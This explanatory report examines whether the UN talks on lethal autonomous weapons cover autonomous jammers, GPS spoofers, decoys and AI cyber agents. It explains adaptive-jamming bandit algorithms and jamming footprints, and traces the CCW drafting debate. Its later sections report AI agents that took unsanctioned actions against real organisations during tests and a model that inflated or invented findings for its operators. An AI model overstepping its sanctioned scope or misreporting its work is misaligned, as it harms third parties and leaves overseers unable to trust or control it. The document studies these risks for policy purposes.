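# Autonomous jamming, deception and cyber systems that rules on lethal weapons may leave out

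## What is the worry about autonomous systems that do not kill?

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 states have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva under the name of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Armed forces also own machines and software that jam radars, feed false positions to navigation receivers or break into computer networks. These can also run with little human direction. The worry is that rules on lethal weapons will not cover them, and that an automated jammer or hacking program could still push two states towards war.

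Signal interference is already common far from any battlefield. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites a regional safety report by the UN's civil aviation agency, which counted 36,253 cases of GPS interference between January 2023 and September 2024. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to abort its approach to Kuopio after interference, then landed on time from another direction. A Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the jamming over Stockholm that November, and an analyst traced it to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. A jammer with a simple on-off switch could have caused all of this, so these incidents show that harm is possible without explosives but provide no evidence about autonomy.

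### Autonomy, signals and code

Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, set out the usual terms for autonomy in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). A robot has sensors that detect its surroundings, a processor that works out a response and effectors that carry it out. A human is "in the loop" if the machine waits for a person's decision, "on the loop" if a supervisor watches and can override it, and "out of the loop" if the machine acts alone. Heyns doubted that supervision is always effective, because machine decisions often take nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them.

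He also distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones, such as household appliances, which work in a structured and predictable setting. An autonomous system can work in an open setting, so its behaviour may be hard to predict, especially when it meets other autonomous systems. These terms do not imply free will, and they apply whether the system's effector is a gun or a radio transmitter.

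Electronic warfare is the military use of the radio spectrum to detect, disrupt or deceive an opponent's radars, communications and navigation. As early as 1904, Russian forces jammed the Japanese naval signals that corrected gunfire at Port Arthur, according to *Electronic Warfare* by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre on air power. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026), from the Association of Old Crows, the field's industry association, divides electronic warfare into attack, protection and support. Support means listening passively to find and identify whoever is transmitting. A jammer that picks its own targets combines support and attack in one machine.

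Jamming floods a receiver with noise or false energy so that it cannot pick up the signal it needs. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, so a ship's or aircraft's navigation system may keep working but show the wrong position. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so a device that records the pulse and sends back an altered copy can make an aircraft appear on the screen where there is none. Decoys offer a false target; JAPCC's *Electronic Protective Measures* gives the example of decoys that divert incoming missiles.

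Cyber operations can reach the same targets through computer networks. The Association of Old Crows gives disabling a radar network and corrupting a logistics database as examples of offensive operations. A cyber agent is software that plans and carries out a series of steps in computer networks with little human direction. Such agents are now usually built around a large language model.

Military writers call an effect kinetic if it works by physical impact or blast, and non-kinetic if it works by signals, data or energy. This distinction is different from the one between lethal and non-lethal effects. A missile that hits an empty radar post is kinetic but kills nobody, while false position data is non-kinetic but could in principle cause a full airliner to crash into a hillside. High-power microwaves are harder to classify because they burn out electronics without any blast.

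### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on perception, one side can cross the other's without noticing.

Escalation is deliberate when a side knowingly crosses a line, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when a side acts deliberately but does not realise that it is crossing a line. RAND takes its main theoretical example from the political scientist Barry Posen's 1980s work on a possible conventional war in Europe. NATO would have suppressed Soviet air-defence radars and attacked missile submarines as part of ordinary operations, and Moscow might have feared that it was losing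 its warning system and its means of retaliation just before a nuclear first strike. Most of that argument still applies if NATO disables the radars with jamming or malware, though a jammed radar, unlike a bombed one, works again once the jamming stops.

Accidental escalation starts with an act that no commander intended. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

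An autonomous jammer could cause either kind of unintended escalation. If a commander approves jamming along a border and misjudges how the neighbour will take it, the escalation is inadvertent. If the machine jams a radar that the commander meant to leave alone, the escalation is accidental. The difference matters for policy because RAND's remedy for inadvertent escalation is to find out and state where the thresholds lie, while its remedy for accidental escalation is to manage one's own forces more tightly.

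### How "lethal" came to frame the debate

Heyns's role explains much of the focus on killing. His brief was unlawful killing, and the report he presented in May 2013 dealt with "lethal autonomous robotics". The definition he used, which both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch endorsed, covers weapons that can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention, and does not mention death. But Heyns added that the important element was the robot's choice of a target and of "the use of lethal force". He called for a global pause before what his statement, reprinted by Lawfare, described as "a world where machines are given the power to kill humans".

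Six months later the subject reached the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, records that the French chair proposed talks on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" on 11 November and that the meeting adopted the mandate on 15 November. France, Mexico and Pakistan stressed the absence of a human from the decision to use lethal force and the problems this creates for accountability. India, China and Cuba asked for changes to the wording, but none of the changes Gandenberger lists affected the word "lethal". Wareham (2013), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*, also used "fully autonomous weapons" and "lethal autonomous robots" to mean the same thing.

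Three informal meetings of experts followed, and in 2016 the CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, the GGE on LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's mandate still included the word "lethal" when the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) cited it, twelve years after states agreed to the first talks.

### Looking beyond killing, and the case for staying with it

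The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has argued most persistently for a wider view. In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, Grand-Clément (2023) observed that UN discussion of military AI had mostly taken place in the GGE on LAWS. She identified 18 "upstream" tasks in command and control, information management, logistics and training that come before anyone selects or engages a target. She argued that talks on military AI should include these tasks, which shape what happens later in an operation. They are also less visible, so decision-makers may find it less controversial to hand them to AI and may do so sooner.

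Jammers fit this scheme badly. Grand-Clément defined weapons for her study as the means of delivering lethal force. A machine that finds a radar and jams it is past the upstream stage because it has selected and engaged a target, but it delivers no lethal force. A wider debate about military AI can therefore still leave out electronic attack.

UNIDIR has since addressed the electromagnetic spectrum directly. In autumn 2026 it published *Electromagnetic disruption, peace and security* (2026) and a study of drones, *Electronic Warfare and Innovations in Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2026), and held a conference in Geneva. Its announcement of the conference, *Innovations Dialogue 2026* (2026), called the spectrum "underexplored in arms control and disarmament discussions". The UN Secretary-General had already covered electromagnetic technologies alongside AI and autonomy in a yearly survey for the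 General Assembly, *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025).

Those who focus on killing have a serious argument. Heyns asked whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to determine who dies, even if the machine obeys the law of war and saves lives on average. If it is wrong, he wrote, no other consideration can justify such weapons. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quotes him as saying that "the taking of any human life deserves as a minimum some deliberation". This objection does not apply to a machine that only jams a radar. Heyns also saw a possible humanitarian gain if future robots might immobilise or disarm a target where soldiers would have killed.

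Dropping the word "lethal" from a rule also raises a practical problem, because its drafters would then have to specify which systems it still excludes. Heyns noted that the same robotic platform can carry a weapon or defuse a roadside bomb, and that clear lines are hard to find in this technology.

But Heyns also warned that states that risk no soldiers of their own may resort to force more readily, and that armed conflict may become normal. This reasoning applies fairly well to jammers and cyber agents, perhaps better than to armed robots, since a government that expects no deaths on either side has even less reason to hold back. So whether lethality is the right boundary depends a good deal on what the rules are for. It is a natural boundary if they are meant to protect people from death by machine decision, but it looks arbitrary if they are meant to keep crises under control.

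### Four claims

The worry about systems that do not kill bundles together four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the others:

1. Rules that take lethality as their scope leave autonomous jammers, decoys and cyber agents out.
2. These systems can escalate a conflict although they kill no one directly.
3. No other body of rules covers them.
4. States should therefore widen the rules on autonomous weapons.

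Careful reading can mostly settle whether the rules on lethal weapons leave out these systems. But a gap in the rules would not show whether the systems are dangerous, since rules on weapons also leave out harmless equipment such as field kitchens.

Opinion is divided on the evidence about escalation. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* (2025) warns that escalation is becoming less predictable as cyber, space and AI capabilities converge. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points out that truly inadvertent wars are rare, but grants that provocative incidents can escalate crises. Both can be right, since a crisis may escalate several steps and still stop short of a war that no government chose.

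Other law may still cover systems that rules on lethal weapons leave out. EconoTimes notes that the regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio, require member states to prevent harmful interference. In a joint statement carried by SpaceDaily, the agency's head and others demanded better protection of satellite navigation from jamming and spoofing. But a rule that applies to a jammer in order to protect airliners may do nothing about how a rival general staff interprets a blank radar screen.

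Wider rules would need a further argument even if the current rules have a gap, the systems make escalation more likely and no other law applies. Widening the rules might stall talks that require consensus, and a separate agreement on dangerous targets might do more good.

### Four example systems

Four partly imaginary systems serve as test cases for each set of rules. A person switches each system on and sets its limits, but nobody approves the individual targets. Three of the systems attack air defences, one with explosives, one with radio energy and one with code, so any difference in how the rules treat these three comes from the means of attack rather than the target.

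- System A is a loitering munition, an aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. It listens for radar emissions, dives on the source and destroys it. Israel's Harpy is a real example, which Heyns listed in 2013 as a "fire-and-forget" weapon against radar emitters.
- System B is an uncrewed aircraft that carries receivers and transmitters and no explosives. Its software identifies the radars in range, chooses which of them to jam and how, with noise or with false echoes, and changes method when a radar changes frequency. The AI-WASP project comes close in its hardware: according to the European Commission's *Factsheet Electronic Warfare* (2025), it will join radio surveillance, secure communications and electronic attack in a single airborne payload.
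- System C stands on the ground near a base or a city. When its sensors detect an approaching drone or missile, it broadcasts false satellite navigation signals to lead the intruder off course. Any other receiver within range, on an airliner or a fishing boat for instance, may accept the same false signals.
- System D is a cyber agent with one instruction, to put a given air-defence network out of action during a set period. It looks for a way in, works its way from machine to machine, and shuts down the software that links the radars to their operators. The radars themselves stay intact, and service returns once the defenders have found the intrusion and rebuilt the system.

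## What can autonomous jammers, decoys and cyber agents do now?

Airborne jammers traditionally work from a library. Engineers record an enemy radar, list its identifying features and prepare a technique to jam it. In flight, the jammer compares the signals it receives with the library and, if it finds a match, runs the technique on file. System B, the uncrewed jammer among the four test cases, has to do more because it changes its method when the radar changes its own.

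A library of known radar signals is little help against a radar that nobody has recorded. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, warned in a programme summary that radars were changing from fixed analogue devices into programmable digital ones with unknown behaviour. Armed forces also reserve some radar settings for wartime so that enemies cannot study them beforehand. *Improving the capabilities of cognitive radar & EW systems*, a paper from the German radio equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz, lists these reserve modes among the problems for fixed libraries. For years, aircraft relied mainly on people to deal with unknown signals. According to The National Interest, the Prowler and the Growler were the only American combat aircraft with some ability to analyse such signals in flight. Both carried electronic warfare officers who worked out a response from experience, so the result depended on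 the officer's skill.

### How an adaptive jammer works

An adaptive jammer ("cognitive" in the industry's language) gives much of that officer's job to software. It goes through five steps and then starts again:

1. Its receivers pick up the signals in the area and separate the one that matters from the friendly, neutral and other hostile transmissions around it.
2. The software classifies the signal. It measures features such as frequency, pulse length and the way the beam sweeps the sky, and from these it estimates whether the radar is searching, tracking one aircraft or guiding a missile.
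3. It chooses a technique, for instance noise on one frequency or a string of false echoes, or it assembles a new one.
4. While transmitting, it watches the opponent's signals for a sign that the technique worked.
5. It keeps the technique, adjusts it or tries another.

Paul Tilghman, a DARPA programme manager, told AFCEA, a US association for military communications, that such systems do all of this in real time. A library jammer can also run the first three steps if the radar is in its library, so the new capability is in the last two.

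Step four is also the least reliable, because the jammer cannot see the opponent's screen and has to infer success from what the opponent transmits next. If a radar that was tracking an aircraft goes back to searching, it has probably lost the track. If it switches frequency, the jamming may have disrupted it, or its operator may be following a schedule. An opponent who knows how the loop works could fake the signs of success and leave the jammer repeating a useless technique.

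Statisticians have a name for the problem in steps three to five: the multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each jamming technique is one machine. The reward is 1 if the opponent's behaviour suggests that the technique worked and 0 if it does not. A jammer that always repeats its best technique so far may never find a better one, while every experiment with another technique costs time. One standard rule gives each technique a score:

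score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of attempts with all techniques and *n* is the number with the technique being scored. The jammer uses whichever technique has the highest score. Suppose noise has worked in 6 attempts out of 10 and false echoes in 1 out of 2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5. With *t* = 12, the second term is 0.70 for noise and 1.58 for false echoes, so the scores are 1.30 and 2.08. The jammer tries false echoes next, although their record is worse, because two attempts are little evidence of how well they work.

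*Jamming Bandits* (2014) applied methods of this family to radio links and proved that a jammer can learn the best strategy with no prior knowledge of the system it attacks. The algorithms learned faster than commonly used forms of reinforcement learning, the broader field of learning by trial and error, and could adapt to opponents who changed strategy. *Linear Jamming Bandits* (2022) pointed out that the earlier method learns more slowly as the number of options grows, because it keeps a separate estimate for every technique. Five waveforms, ten power levels and twenty timings make 1,000 combinations, and trying each one 20 times would take 20,000 attempts, which would be difficult during an air raid. The later method describes each technique by a few features and learns how those features affect the result, so one attempt gives information about many techniques.

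Both papers analyse idealised communication links, so they are evidence that the learning problem can be solved, but not that a jammer has solved it against a modern air defence. The mathematics also matters for anyone supervising a learning jammer, because the jammer must sometimes transmit signals whose effects nobody knows, including its designers. Its reward counts only the target's behaviour and excludes effects on other receivers in range unless the designers find a way to measure those too.

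### Why jamming spills over

A satellite navigation signal can have many receivers besides the one being jammed. A GPS satellite orbits about 20,000 kilometres up, and its civilian signal reaches the ground at about −128.5 dBm, less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt. The unit dBm gives power in decibels (dB) relative to one milliwatt, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

In this example, a 1-watt transmitter, about as powerful as a walkie-talkie, is 10 kilometres from the receiver, with nothing in between and simple antennas at both ends.

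- One watt is 1,000 milliwatts, or 30 dBm.
- The loss over distance in free space is 20 log₁₀(*d*) + 20 log₁₀(*f*) + 32.45 decibels, with *d* in kilometres and *f* in megahertz. For 10 kilometres and the GPS frequency of 1,575 megahertz this is 20 + 63.95 + 32.45 = 116.4 dB.
- The jamming therefore arrives at 30 − 116.4 = −86.4 dBm.
- The gap to the satellite signal is 128.5 − 86.4 = 42.1 dB. Ten to the power of 4.21 is about 16,000, so the jammer is some 16,000 times stronger.

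This overstates the damage somewhat. A GPS receiver has a copy of the code in the satellite's signal, so it can detect that signal under interference hundreds or even thousands of times stronger. A gap of 42 dB is still at or beyond the limit for an ordinary civilian receiver.

Distance gives limited protection from jamming, because each doubling reduces the signal by only 6 dB. A 100-watt transmitter therefore has the same effect at 100 kilometres as a 1-watt transmitter has at 10. Hills and the curve of the Earth protect receivers on the ground, but an airliner at 10,000 metres is in the line of sight of transmitters up to about 400 kilometres away. Spoofing needs even less power, since the false signal has to be only a little stronger than the real one. System C, which broadcasts false positions to mislead an incoming drone, would therefore also reach any aircraft or ship in view that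 uses the same signal.

If software sets the power, it also sets the size of this footprint. A 20 dB increase makes the radius ten times larger and the area a hundred times larger, as far as the terrain allows. A directional antenna narrows the beam, but the signal still continues past the target.

### From DARPA's programmes to equipment in service

Much of the public record on adaptive jamming goes back to two DARPA programmes of the 2010s, which AFCEA calls sister programmes. *BLADE* (Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare) dealt with wireless communications. It was meant to move the development of countermeasures from the laboratory, where people did most of the work by hand, to the field. It was also meant to assess the damage from changes the jammer could observe over the air, which is step four of the loop. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) did the same for radars.

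The defence company BAE Systems received its first ARC award in 2013 (*Revolutionary Electronic Warfare Technology to Detect and Counter Emerging Radar Threats*, 2013). It announced a second phase with a prototype in 2014 (*New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats*, 2014) and reported a further $13.3 million in 2016 (*DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract*, 2016). Joshua Niedzwiecki, a director at the company, told Microwave Journal that the aim was to characterise a radar nobody had seen before, build a countermeasure and assess it within a "tactically relevant timeframe".

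BAE Systems was to write algorithms for existing electronic warfare systems. An air force could therefore, in principle, turn a library jammer into an adaptive one with a software update, and an inspector who looked at the aircraft before and after would see the same pod.

It is much harder to establish which armed forces have made that change. Companies have used words such as "cognitive" and "adaptive" freely for a decade, often for different things. In Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare*, a Lockheed Martin director says that Block 2 of SEWIP, the US Navy's shipboard electronic warfare programme, "is designed to deal with adaptive radars". But Block 2 mainly improves the ship's ability to detect signals, and a system can recognise an adaptive radar without being able to adapt its own jamming.

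Two European cases come closer. StormShroud, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a radar jammer ahead of crewed fighters, entered service with the Royal Air Force in May 2025. Its hardware is very nearly that of System B, but the RAF's public descriptions don't make clear how far the software picks its own targets and techniques. In 2023 Germany decided to fit some of its Eurofighters with an electronic warfare suite from the Swedish company Saab, with AI from the German company Helsing to process radar signals on board. It planned to have the aircraft ready around 2030. The European Union's AI-WASP payload is still in development.

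Armed forces field uncrewed jammers and are buying AI that classifies signals. Public evidence does not establish whether any jammer in service learns new techniques in flight. This is partly because of secrecy, as a jammer becomes less useful once the enemy knows its methods, so the lack of evidence should not count for much either way.

Decoys are better documented, partly because people photograph the wreckage. The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy is a small jet-powered missile without a warhead. It transmits signals that make it look like a much larger aircraft on radar, and one version also carries a jammer. The crew loads its route before launch. Russia sends cheap foam and plywood drones, such as the Gerbera, into Ukraine alongside armed ones so that the defenders waste missiles on them. Several of the roughly twenty Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025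 were of this type.

Most of these decoys are automatic in Heyns's sense, because they follow a plan and do not respond to what they meet. They deceive well without autonomy. If software let a group of decoys react to the defenders' radars, with some turning away as a real formation would, the deception would be more convincing, but the group's behaviour would be harder for its own side to predict.

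### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Malware could act without its operators long before language-model agents existed. Stuxnet, which investigators generally attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and was discovered in 2010. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers could not steer the code once it was inside and had to program all its behavior in advance. Stuxnet copied itself from computer to computer and checked each one for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. When it found that arrangement, it changed how the centrifuges ran, and one of its routines replayed normal readings to the plant's staff. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges.

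The code also spread far beyond Natanz. By the end of September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran, and had found traces of the code in more than 155 countries. Almost none of the infected computers outside the target suffered physical damage, because the destructive part of the code ran only if it detected the right controllers.

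NotPetya had no comparable check. The American and British governments say Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software; Russia denies it. The code spread automatically through company networks and scrambled the data on the machines it reached, with no working way to recover it. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. NotPetya also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. A White House estimate put the total damage above $10 billion.

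Both programs spread widely, but they did different amounts of damage, largely because programmers had written a few conditions into one and not the other. Neither program learned or planned anything. Both followed fixed rules, too fast and too far away for people to supervise them, so people can lose control of non-kinetic weapons that don't use AI.

### How a cyber agent works

A cyber agent replaces the fixed rules with a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model a goal and a set of tools. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step, until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget. In larger systems, one part divides the work among several copies of the model, which run in parallel.

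The agent's cycle resembles the adaptive jammer's, but its range of possible actions is far wider because it can write a new tool when none of its existing ones fits, while a jammer can only choose among waveforms that its transmitter can produce. Stuxnet tested for its target with a condition in code that was either true or false, whereas an agent's model has to interpret an instruction such as "only the air-defence network" in a setting its operators may never have seen. Operators can also add hard technical limits, such as a list of permitted addresses, but they have to know the network beforehand to write that list.

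### What agents have done in tests

The strongest results for cyber agents come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In spring 2026, its standard test was a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

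AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no weak path for the model to find. The models had one objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and received no human help.

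In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty. Even a 78% success rate would be remarkable, though, because AISI had expected the network to hold for much longer.

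*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. One built-in Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A set-up error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But larger budgets, better supporting software or a human partner could have improved the results.

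The lack of defenders matters most when comparing these results with System D, whose target is an air-defence network. A military operator in a crisis would presumably notice odd behaviour within 15 hours and start disconnecting systems. Such a network may also run on specialised equipment and have few outside connections. Administrative control is often a step towards shutting a system down, but Zero Energy did not test a shutdown or whether an agent could confine the effects to the target.

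AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". The second condition closely matches System D. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported a separate test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

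### Agents outside their limits

Tests have also shown an agent going beyond its task. In the summer of 2026 AISI asked another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its usual practice, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these actions as "sustained".

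Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that an outside partner had built for the company. The task described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected the models to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported three affected organisations in July, after OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which Anthropic found in records that its first search had missed. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million records of model activity and found the same four cases and no others as severe.

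Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

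The two observed rates, four serious cases in 481 million records and 9 in 43 runs, are hard to combine because they come from very different conditions. Most of the 481 million records had nothing to do with hacking, and many of the models had no way to reach the internet. In the 43 runs, a capable model with its safeguards off had a hacking task and internet access. A military cyber agent would work under conditions much more like those of the 43 runs, although armed forces could train and constrain their agents differently and might do it better. The cases with the set-up error show a different risk, since better obedience would not have helped much if the agent had wrong information about where it was operating.

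### What spies and armed forces are known to use

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It had seen criminals use its models for intrusions earlier that summer, but people still directed those.

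In the September campaign, the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It explored networks, found weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, at times performing several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploration to active intrusion, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of what to take. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

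Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it inferred the AI's share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It could see what the group did with Claude but not what else the group used. The report's phrase "largely executed without human intervention" slightly overstates the AI's autonomy. In Heyns's terms, a human was in the loop at each major decision and absent between them. The value of the operators' approvals is uncertain, because they were based on reports written by the model, which often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by listing passwords that did not work. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

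A year later the obstacle looks smaller, at least for goals with a clear test of success. In Zero Energy, the models had to recover one specific secret, so an invented answer would not have counted. An order to keep an attack's effects inside one network has no such test, because the agent may cause damage in places it cannot see.

Almost nothing is public about armed forces' use of cyber agents. Governments buy jammers through published contracts and display them at air shows, but they rarely admit to using offensive code, even years later. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged Stuxnet. System D is therefore a projection from tests and espionage, though it may not be far from what those already show. Anthropic found signs that the group behind the 2025 campaign had handed persistent access to other teams after completing the first intrusions, and access used to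 steal files can often be used to shut a system down.

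## Do the UN talks on autonomous weapons cover systems that do not kill?

States discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW, a 1980 treaty whose full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". Neither phrase requires a weapon to kill. Most of the treaty's rules are in separate protocols, each on one type of weapon, and one of these bans lasers designed to blind people.

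The word "lethal" has been in the mandate for the talks since 2013. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the 2024 to 2026 mandate, which required the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it as comments came in.

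### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a LAWS as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". It must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. "Functionally integrated" means that the parts work together even if they are in different places, such as sensors on one vehicle and a launcher on another. The draft does not define "weapon", "engage" or "target".

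Under subparagraph A, a system still counts as a LAWS even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Under B, it still counts even if people can use it "in a way that does not result in loss of life", for example to damage objects or cause injury. C allows later changes to the description.

Subparagraph B allows two readings. The narrow reading is that a LAWS must be able to kill, and B only makes clear that it remains a LAWS when it is used just to destroy an object, such as an empty truck. The wide reading is that "lethal" is just part of the name, since the opening sentence contains no condition about death, so a machine that could never kill anyone may also qualify. The narrow reading fits the grammar better, because B starts from "a LAWS" and describes one way of using it. But the wide reading had defenders, including Nigeria, which praised the description as functional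 and technologically neutral.

### Three disputed words

Delegates spent the afternoon of 31 August 2026, the first day of the group's last session, on this passage, which was by then paragraph 25 of a draft report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript made by speech-recognition software, so it is not an official record, but the delegates' positions are clear enough.

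The Chair proposed saying that a LAWS would engage a target "with lethal force", and he said openly that he needed the phrase to get consensus. South Korea, the United States and Australia supported it. Australia's delegate explained that a system would have to be capable of lethal force to count as a LAWS, but that subparagraph B would still cover lethal weapons that people use in a non-lethal way.

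China wanted a much narrower scope, limited to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate said that a system meant mainly to mark or light up targets might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone, and that a test based on capability alone would then make it a LAWS. India had earlier suggested replacing "can" with "designed to". Russia had asked for "causing death to a person" but was willing to accept a phrase such as "with lethal consequences".

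Most of the other speakers who addressed the three words questioned or opposed them. Panama's delegate pointed out that IHL has no definition of lethal force, and asked whether a weapon that causes a civilian to lose a limb would fall outside the text. Austria, Cuba, Nigeria and Peru saw a conflict between the words and subparagraph B. Switzerland asked exactly what the others were trying to exclude, and suggested "with force".

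Nobody that afternoon mentioned jamming, spoofing, electronic warfare or cyber operations by name. Brazil came closest when it proposed the term "physical force", which would leave out systems that "do not necessarily cause kinetic or physical effects". Its delegate said that many delegations wanted the paragraph to exclude such systems. Brazil took this position even though it is among the states pushing hardest for a treaty and had just objected to "lethal" as too restrictive. Ireland noted that some "non-kinetic targeting", such as surveillance, involves no force at all, but it raised this as a reason not to reopen the definition and didn't ask for such systems to be included. Ukraine saw no need to discuss lethal, kinetic or any other kind of force.

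So the argument was about machines that injure people or damage objects. France added that a narrow description would create no legal void because IHL would still apply to systems outside it, and the Chair agreed.

### What the Chair put on record

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, the Chair explained before the adoption how the group understood paragraph 25. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, "including the manner of engagement", and that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered but not adopted proposals in those terms. On 31 August he had illustrated why design is a poor guide with the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved extremely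 effective against tanks.

"Manner of engagement" suggests that the paragraph still specifies some kind of force. In August, the Chair narrowed the choice to "with lethal force" or "with force". The transcript does not show which one he put on the screen before the adoption, so this section considers both.

The Chair also explained subparagraph (a), which had gained a second sentence since December. A system counts as a LAWS even if people have set the characteristics of its possible targets. It does not count if the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". His example of such a group was a particular formation that the personnel had identified. If they set only a category of targets and the system chooses within it, the system still counts as a LAWS.

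### The four systems under each wording

The table shows how the main wordings apply to the four example systems. It omits the exception for targets that people have chosen themselves, which matters mostly for System D.

| Wording | A: loitering munition | B: jammer | C: spoofer | D: cyber agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "engage a target" (December 2025) | covered | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
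| "with lethal force" (Chair's proposal) | covered | outside | probably outside | probably outside |
| "with force" (Switzerland) | covered | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
| "with physical force" (Brazil) | covered | outside | unsettled | probably outside |
| "with lethal consequences" (Russia) | covered | probably outside | possibly covered | probably outside |
| "designed primarily to cause death" (China) | probably outside | outside | outside | outside |

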